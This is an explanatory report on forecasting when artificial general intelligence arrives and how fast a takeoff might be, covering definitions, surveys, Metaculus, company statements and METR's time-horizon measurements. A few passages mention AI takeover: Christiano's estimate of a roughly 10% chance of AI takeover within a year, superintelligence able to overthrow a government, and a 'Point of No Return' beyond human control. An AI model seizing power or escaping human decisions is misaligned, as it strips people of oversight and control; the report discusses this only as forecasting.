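# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive and recognising a rapid takeoff

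## What AGI and takeoff mean, and how a forecast is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Forecasters use *timeline* to mean an estimate of when AI will reach such a milestone, and *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Timelines and takeoff are linked because AI research is itself mental work. If AI can do that research, each advance may speed up the next, and the speed of takeoff could matter as much as the year AGI arrives.

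In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, until human intelligence fell far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a prediction quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Nobody did, but his forecast was easier to check than many later ones because it specified an event, a deadline and a rough probability.

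In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the organisation AI Impacts described an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53% of respondents gave this at least an even chance.

### The date depends on the definition

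In the same survey, the forecast date depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

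Those answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job, and full automation should arrive no later than 2047. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which takes time, but elsewhere they treat the 69-year gap as an effect of wording. Wording probably explains more of the gap, because respondents were told to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues also note that asking the question differently can move the median by ten to fifteen years, even under a single definition.

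Definitions of AGI differ in which people the AI is compared with and on which tasks. OpenAI refers in its charter to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which tasks count or how many make up "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead adapted the tests that psychologists use to measure human cognition. Their scale covers ten abilities and uses a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe weakness in long-term memory.

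One of the more careful definitions of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

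The details of the definition affect the date. The word "every" means that one profession that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years. The price cap excludes a system that does a lawyer's work for fifty times a lawyer's pay. Machines that outperform people at every task would need capable robots, but AGI in this sense would not, because the panel leaves out physical work.

AI research is the ability that matters most for takeoff, and a system could have it while still being poor at legal work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore tracks a series of narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets the Automated Coder milestone at the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly sets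 the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone at the point where a company would rather keep its AI systems for research than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The higher milestone of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) requires a system to be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

Defining a milestone by a hypothetical choice avoids any argument about which benchmark to trust. But no company will ever face that exact choice, so outsiders have to infer what it would do. Separate milestones are still useful, because a headline such as "AGI in 2027" would hide how much the forecasts for them differ. In November 2026, all the forecasters in the group thought SAR was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, yet they gave TED-AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

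### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some forecasters disagree about dates because they are predicting different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. *Capability* begins when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. *Deployment* comes when people build that ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale. Most milestones that AI researchers discuss belong to the first stage.

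| Milestone | What it takes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability |
| SAR | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI | Capability |
| TED-AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | Capability |
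| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI leads the best people by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks | Capability |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | A system on sale outperforms strong professionals across non-physical work, within a price limit | Start of deployment |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by making economic growth ten times faster | Transformation |

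The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, the productivity gain took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring and motors. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume the historical gaps will hold for AI, which seems right, though how long the gaps will be remains uncertain. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

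Other timelines end at events that do not fit neatly into any stage. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the time until people are functionally out of the loop in AI research and the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That last date may matter most to anyone who wants to prepare, and it could come before the economy visibly transforms.

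### Two ways to measure the speed of takeoff

The obvious measure of takeoff speed is the time between two capability milestones. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Usage has changed since then. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project treats any takeoff of less than a year as fast, including those lasting months, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

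The choice of milestones matters as much as the labels. Lifland measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to ASI, and in December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The researcher Tom Davidson started from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected AI to be able to do all of them about three years later, and to be significantly superhuman within another year. His forecast therefore gives a takeoff of up to about four years if measured from 20% of jobs, but less than one year if measured from 100%.

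The other measure is world output, the total value of what the world produces. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that has become standard. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

The test involves growth rates far outside modern experience. At a steady annual growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Growth of 3% a year, roughly the recent world rate, doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense includes four years of growth at about six times today's rate.

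The word "complete" in the test means that the four years must end before the one year begins. If the intervals could overlap, the test would be trivial, because output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling. Suppose that output grows by 3%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%. Over the first four years it rises by a factor of 1.90, just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If the first four rates are 5%, 10%, 25% and 45% instead, the factor is 2.09 and the takeoff counts as slow, although people living through the two cases would hardly notice the difference.

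History gives little support for expecting a fast takeoff by this standard. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) generalises the test to any length of time, looking for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over an interval up to four times as long. It finds only two candidates, 4000 to 3000 BC and, on very sparse records, 10,000 to 4000 BC, which includes the beginning of agriculture. On those estimates, growth has sped up gradually enough over the past five thousand years to count as slow under Christiano's test. However, no technology in that period could do research on improving itself.

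Steady progress in AI can still fail the test for a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may be too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output until shortly before it dominates. Suppose the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, while the AI-driven part starts out tiny and multiplies by the same factor every year, with no sudden jump. If the factor is three, world output rises about 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the factor is four, output rises only about 1.7-fold in those years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

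Christiano expected a slow takeoff. Developers can usually build a weaker version of a technology before the strong one, and he argued that a weaker version of powerful AI would already be valuable enough to speed up the economy. People who expect a fast takeoff often reply that humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees, despite having similar brains. If weaker AI resembles the chimpanzee, it may have little economic value until the last step in its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of that view, thinks growth might stay near 5% a year until a catastrophe, in which case a takeoff would never show up in economic output.

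Someone who expects a slow takeoff can still expect it soon. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano saw a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The capability stage of a takeoff is measured by the time between milestones, and transformation by world output. The capability stage could be over in the laboratories before economic statistics show unusual growth, so a forecast of "fast" or "slow" takeoff is unclear unless the forecaster says which of the two it describes.

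### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. A fuller statement is a probability distribution over the possible years, including the possibility that the event never happens. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The *mode* is the most likely year. For AI milestones, the mode is usually earlier than the median because the distribution has a long right tail. Progress could stall for many reasons, such as a shortage of chips or money or a missing idea, and each could add decades.

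In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He placed 40 percentage points of probability in the five years between the first two dates, or 8 points a year. The next 40 points are spread over more than fifty years, at less than one point a year. The most probable single years are therefore in the near future, even though half of the probability lies after mid-2032. The group has since moved its dates much earlier.

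Confusing the mode with the median has caused misunderstanding. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of superhuman AI, *AI 2027*, and many readers took its title as a prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode) at the time of publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. A forecaster whose median is later than the modal year thinks the event probably will not have happened by the end of that year.

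Forecasts can also mislead when readers overlook their conditions. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% removes the assumption and gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds reached in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The AI Futures Project's dates for SAR are also conditional, because they assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Someone who agrees with all the project's claims about the technology but expects a pause should therefore hold later dates.

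### Deciding whether the forecast came true

A forecast also needs a *resolution criterion*, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. The most common mistake is to describe the event so loosely that supporters and critics can both claim they were right. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, but gave no test for deciding whether such AI had arrived and no probability that it would arrive by then.

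In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research interprets powerful AI as AI that could completely or almost completely automate AI research and development, the scientific work that people can do remotely at almost any given company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Anthropic's prediction fails if AI plainly cannot do these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Redwood assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50%. Redwood's own estimate, made in late 2025 before the faster progress of 2026, was about 6%. With both probabilities stated, the outcome can favour one forecast over the other, though a single miss is weak evidence against a 50% forecast.

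Somebody also has to apply the rule, and every choice of judge has a drawback. A published measurement is the easiest to check. LEAP, for instance, asks when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The answer will be clear, but it will only cover software. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus also need conditions that anyone can verify when they write questions about AGI. This makes the target narrower and easier to reach, and Sarma and colleagues think it probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of expert surveys.

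LEAP uses a vote among experts for AGI itself. A vote can cover the broad concept, but it depends on opinion. Employees of AI companies are best placed to say whether AI has automated AI research, but the public may have to wait for their answer because a company can keep its strongest systems private.

### Signs that come early and signs that come late

Most of these questions will resolve too late to guide decisions, so forecasters also watch for signs along the way. A *leading sign* appears before a takeoff or early in it. A *lagging sign* appears only after a delay, such as the time it takes to run a clinical trial or build a power station. The three stages are a rough guide to which signs lead and which lag. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research that AI itself performs the most relevant leading sign of rapid gains. They suggest that planners who assume long timelines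 should think again if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if more than half of AI research is automated. National productivity and growth are lagging signs.

How much a lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in one year and a sign takes five years to appear, the absence of that sign during the year is no evidence against a takeoff. Someone who judged electricity only by factory productivity would have thought it unimportant for decades.

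Early signs of a takeoff appear quickly but are hard to interpret. By autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, according to Redwood Research, but some Anthropic employees put the resulting speed-up at only 20 to 40%. A sign's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if a takeoff is under way than if it is not.

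### A model question

The question below uses LEAP's definition of AGI. It counts only systems that are for sale, because outsiders cannot check the others, so it may resolve some time after the capability first exists. It names a substitute judge in case the panel closes, and it separates the chance of a deliberate slowdown from the forecaster's view of the technology.

> In what year will most LEAP panellists first agree that AGI exists? AGI here means an AI system on public sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a running cost of no more than five times that of the equivalent human labour. Systems that a company uses only internally do not count. The answer is the year in which the Forecasting Research Institute first publishes a survey where more than half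 of the responding panellists agree that such a system exists. Before the question opens, its author names five judges, who decide by majority vote each December if the institute stops running the panel. Forecasters give the probability that this happens by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2100, and the probability that it happens later or never. Their first set of probabilities includes the possibility that governments or companies pause or slow AI development, and a second set assumes that they do not.

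## Comparing the forecasts that experts, crowds and companies give

Forecasts current at the end of 2026 put AGI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Surveys of researchers give the latest dates. Forecasts on the platform Metaculus point to about 2030, and company leaders mostly expect AGI in the late 2020s. Several independent forecasters think AI could take over AI research during 2027.

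### The survey of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, is the largest survey and the source of the medians of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. In autumn 2023, Grace's team questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Both methods should produce the same forecasts, but people's answers tend to imply later dates when the years are fixed for them.

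The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not the median researcher's guess. The same curve reaches 10% in 2027, so even this survey's average forecast included some chance of very short timelines.

Sarma and colleagues report wording effects of ten to fifteen years, about as large as the 13-year drop in the median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That drop is still informative because both surveys used the same wording. Comparing the 2023 median of 2047 with a date from a differently worded survey is much less informative.

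The survey's respondents also gave their answers before AI companies released models that reason at length or agents that can work on software for hours. The paper did not come out in a journal until October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treat it as the most recent large survey of experts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP can track changes of opinion better because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The surveys also include 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and will run through 2028. Panellists explain their numerical answers, and their explanations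 in the first three surveys came to 1.7 million words.

Only 20 of the panel's industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so it is not a panel of AI enthusiasts. Murphy's co-authors include Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, and Arvind Narayanan, who is known for arguing, together with Sayash Kapoor, that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

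An expert's profession makes little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared the professions on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), where chance alone would produce about 5%. The economists on the panel are therefore about as optimistic about AI progress as the people who work in the industry, despite economists' reputation for scepticism.

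In the survey of April and May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI has arrived, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Without that condition, they give even odds of agreement by about 2057, assuming the probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, but their median date was 2047.

These dates are for when experts agree that AGI exists, which might be some years after it is built. The remaining 20% includes both the possibility that nobody builds AGI this century and the possibility that somebody does, or may have, but the panel cannot agree about it.

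The panel's views have shifted gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Where the two groups differed in the earlier surveys, experts tended to expect faster progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AGI sooner than experts did. They also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030.

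### How a vote share became a probability

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of events. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, completes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures on its own. The announcement originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, which was misleading because the figure was a predicted share of votes, not a probability.

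titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through examples of the difference. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it does not, the expert expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average predicted share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average, 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. An expert who believes 23% could therefore answer 20% or 36% depending on the scoring rule, and nobody could work out the belief from the answer alone.

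It is also unclear which question the panellists thought they were answering. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. After the criticism, the institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a prediction about a vote, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been. titotal accepts the need for scorable questions but would also ask experts for their own probabilities, which seems the better design. The mistake affects one of the 18 questions in those first surveys and does not affect the 2026 AGI forecast, for which panellists gave a probability and a year.

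Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030. If so, the choice of scenarios may have led respondents to give faster forecasts. The objection still has some force for robots, but it is out of date for mathematics. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Patel (2026) describes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* how AI took 88 hours in autumn 2026 to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. A year earlier, LEAP's median expert had given AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve one by 2040.

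### Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. It has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The less demanding one concerns "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The other, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), requires a system to pass for human in a two-hour conversation that includes images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on fixed tests of knowledge and programming.

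In mid-2026 the median forecast for Barnett's question was November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been October 2033 in October 2025, so it moved about three years earlier in less than a year. The date for weakly general AI hardly moved, from August to September 2027.

Neither question measures how well AI can do people's jobs. An AI system could meet all of Barnett's conditions and still do most office jobs badly. It could also do every office job well but fail Barnett's conditions because it had no robot to build the car. The Metaculus date is therefore a poor substitute for LEAP's, even though both appear in headlines as dates for AGI.

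The platform's forecasts for separate questions also do not fit together well. About 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, but only 357 had forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI. The smaller group's median was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the larger group expects general AI. Medians from different questions need not add up exactly, but superintelligence should not come before general AI. Anyone who combines figures from the platform should check how many people contributed to each one.

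### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies give earlier dates, usually without a probability. *Introducing LEAP* collects several of their statements. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI with all human cognitive capabilities was "maybe" five to ten years away (2030 to 2035), possibly nearer five.

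OpenAI has also set a narrower target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is closer to the SAR milestone than to AGI. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff without expecting to meet it.

These leaders know about models and research results that outsiders have not seen, but they also need to attract investors and employees. One reader, commenting on Benjamin Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030*, argued that such incentives make the leaders' statements weak evidence. Recent experience suggests otherwise, at least for short-range predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, while superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress. The larger problem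 is that the leaders' predictions are vague. Altman, for instance, did not define AGI.

### Independent forecasters after November 2026

In early November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of its own use of AI. Several independent forecasters then published earlier dates.

The AI Futures Project, which models how AI speeds up AI research, had already brought some of its forecast dates forward that year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project's dates changed only slightly, and Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, gave even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027.

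Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, saw a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He also told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He has not given a median, and a 1 in 3 chance within a year is compatible with a median several years away.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, changed his mind more abruptly. Early in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. AI now excels at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. Patel argues that much of AI research consists of such problems, since researchers can measure whether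 a new method makes training more efficient.

The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies care less about new theory than mathematicians do and mostly need methods that work. This reply is plausible for small improvements to existing methods, but less convincing if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has yet thought to test.

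Mowshowitz welcomed the move towards shorter timelines but thought some people were taking it too far. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also wondered why people had needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing similar information about their own progress for months.

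Some forecasters did not move their dates to the late 2020s. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median for full automation is 2040. Other well-known sceptics have argued mainly about methods or adoption. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have argued for years that language models lack abilities that general intelligence needs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. Neither argument implies a date for AGI, because someone might find the missing method next year, and a capable system might exist long before most businesses use it.

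### The dates side by side

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of all occupations | Median 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 if it happens before 2100; about 2057 without that condition |
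| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | Median November 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI, without a definition | Probably before the end of January 2029 |
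| Hassabis | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 1 in 3 within a year without a slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
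| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

An average of these dates would be meaningless because the rows describe different events.

### Why 2027 and 2050 can both appear in one year

Different definitions explain part of the gap. SAR concerns only AI research inside one company, while LEAP's definition of AGI requires a product on sale and a vote by the panel. A person could expect SAR in 2027 and LEAP's vote several years later without contradiction.

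But a few years for product launches and expert debate cannot explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and such a system would be capable enough for LEAP's definition, though it might not yet be on sale. LEAP's median expert gave only about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039.

The date of a forecast matters too, especially when the evidence changes as quickly as it has in 2026. LEAP asked its panel about AGI six months before METR's report. The evidence changed even during the three weeks of that survey. When it opened, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos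 model.

Forecasters have often changed their dates in the same direction at around the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people and groups who have published repeated forecasts using roughly the same definition of AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Several, including Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved to later dates during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. LEAP's experts might also give earlier dates if asked again now, but their dates shifted only slightly over the previous nine months, which is a reason not to assume a jump to 2030.

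Selection also affects these comparisons. FutureSearch could only include people who publish precise dates and revise them, and someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to revise a date every few months. Bouchard makes a similar point about Metaculus, which is popular in online communities where many people expect AGI soon. LEAP has less of this problem because it chose experts across several fields, but few of its members can see what is happening inside the leading AI companies.

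A forecaster's financial interests are a limited guide to the date they give. A company that wants investment has a reason to promise AGI soon, yet Hassabis and Erdil, both at Google DeepMind, give some of the later dates in the industry. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but thinks the companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their research from theft. The AI Futures Project has no AI product to sell, but it campaigns for a slowdown, and short timelines make the case for one more urgent.

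Some disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself through better algorithms while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this will probably produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it about a 20% chance and thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher probability.

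Comparing medians makes their disagreement look larger than it is. If Erdil raised his 20% to just over 50%, his median for that kind of AI would fall before 2029, no matter how late he otherwise expected it. A difference of about 30 percentage points over one feedback loop can therefore move a median by a decade or more. Both men said their probabilities did not differ hugely, and both thought society needed a serious plan in either case.

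### How much weight each source deserves

For questions about AI research inside the leading companies over the next two or three years, the forecasts of November 2026 deserve the most weight because they use the newest evidence and explain their reasoning. But they are not independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason for changing their forecast, Patel also cites it, and Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines because of it. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, several of these forecasts are probably too early for the same reason.

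LEAP is the best source of forecasts for AGI defined as a product that can do most non-physical work. Its definition is clear, its panel is broad, and the institute can later check whose forecasts were right. Its AGI forecast predates the November report, so 2050 is probably somewhat late as of December 2026. The survey by Grace and colleagues is more useful as a record of how widely AI researchers disagreed in 2023 than as a current estimate.

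Metaculus is most useful for tracking how forecasts change, because its forecasters can respond within hours and its question has stayed the same since 2020. A three-year shift in the forecast date is easier to interpret than the date itself, which depends partly on how soon a robot can build a model car. Company leaders' statements are most useful for learning what the companies are trying to build and how soon. They deserve more weight when the leader describes a specific system, gives a probability and expects the system within months, because outsiders can soon check the claim.

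## Extrapolating from measured AI capabilities

The simplest way to predict when advanced AI will arrive is to measure how quickly AI has improved and assume it will keep improving at the same rate. Forecasters most often do this with METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project considers METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

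### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Usually about four people attempt each task. If too few succeed, METR uses an expert's figure instead, as it did for 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

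The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR gives an AI agent the same instructions and runs it six times on each task. It then fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A more capable AI has a higher *α*, while *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. For example, if *β* = 0.6, an AI with *α* = 1.2 has a horizon of 4 minutes, about the same as GPT-4's, and raising *α* to 1.8 doubles the horizon to 8 minutes.

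Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates. The steady doubling appears only when METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, so the exponential trend comes from the data rather than the method.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

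### The November 2026 update

When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the best AI had a time horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks soon started to become too easy for AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR first expanded the set in January, from 170 tasks to 228. Tasks lasting at least eight hours increased from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

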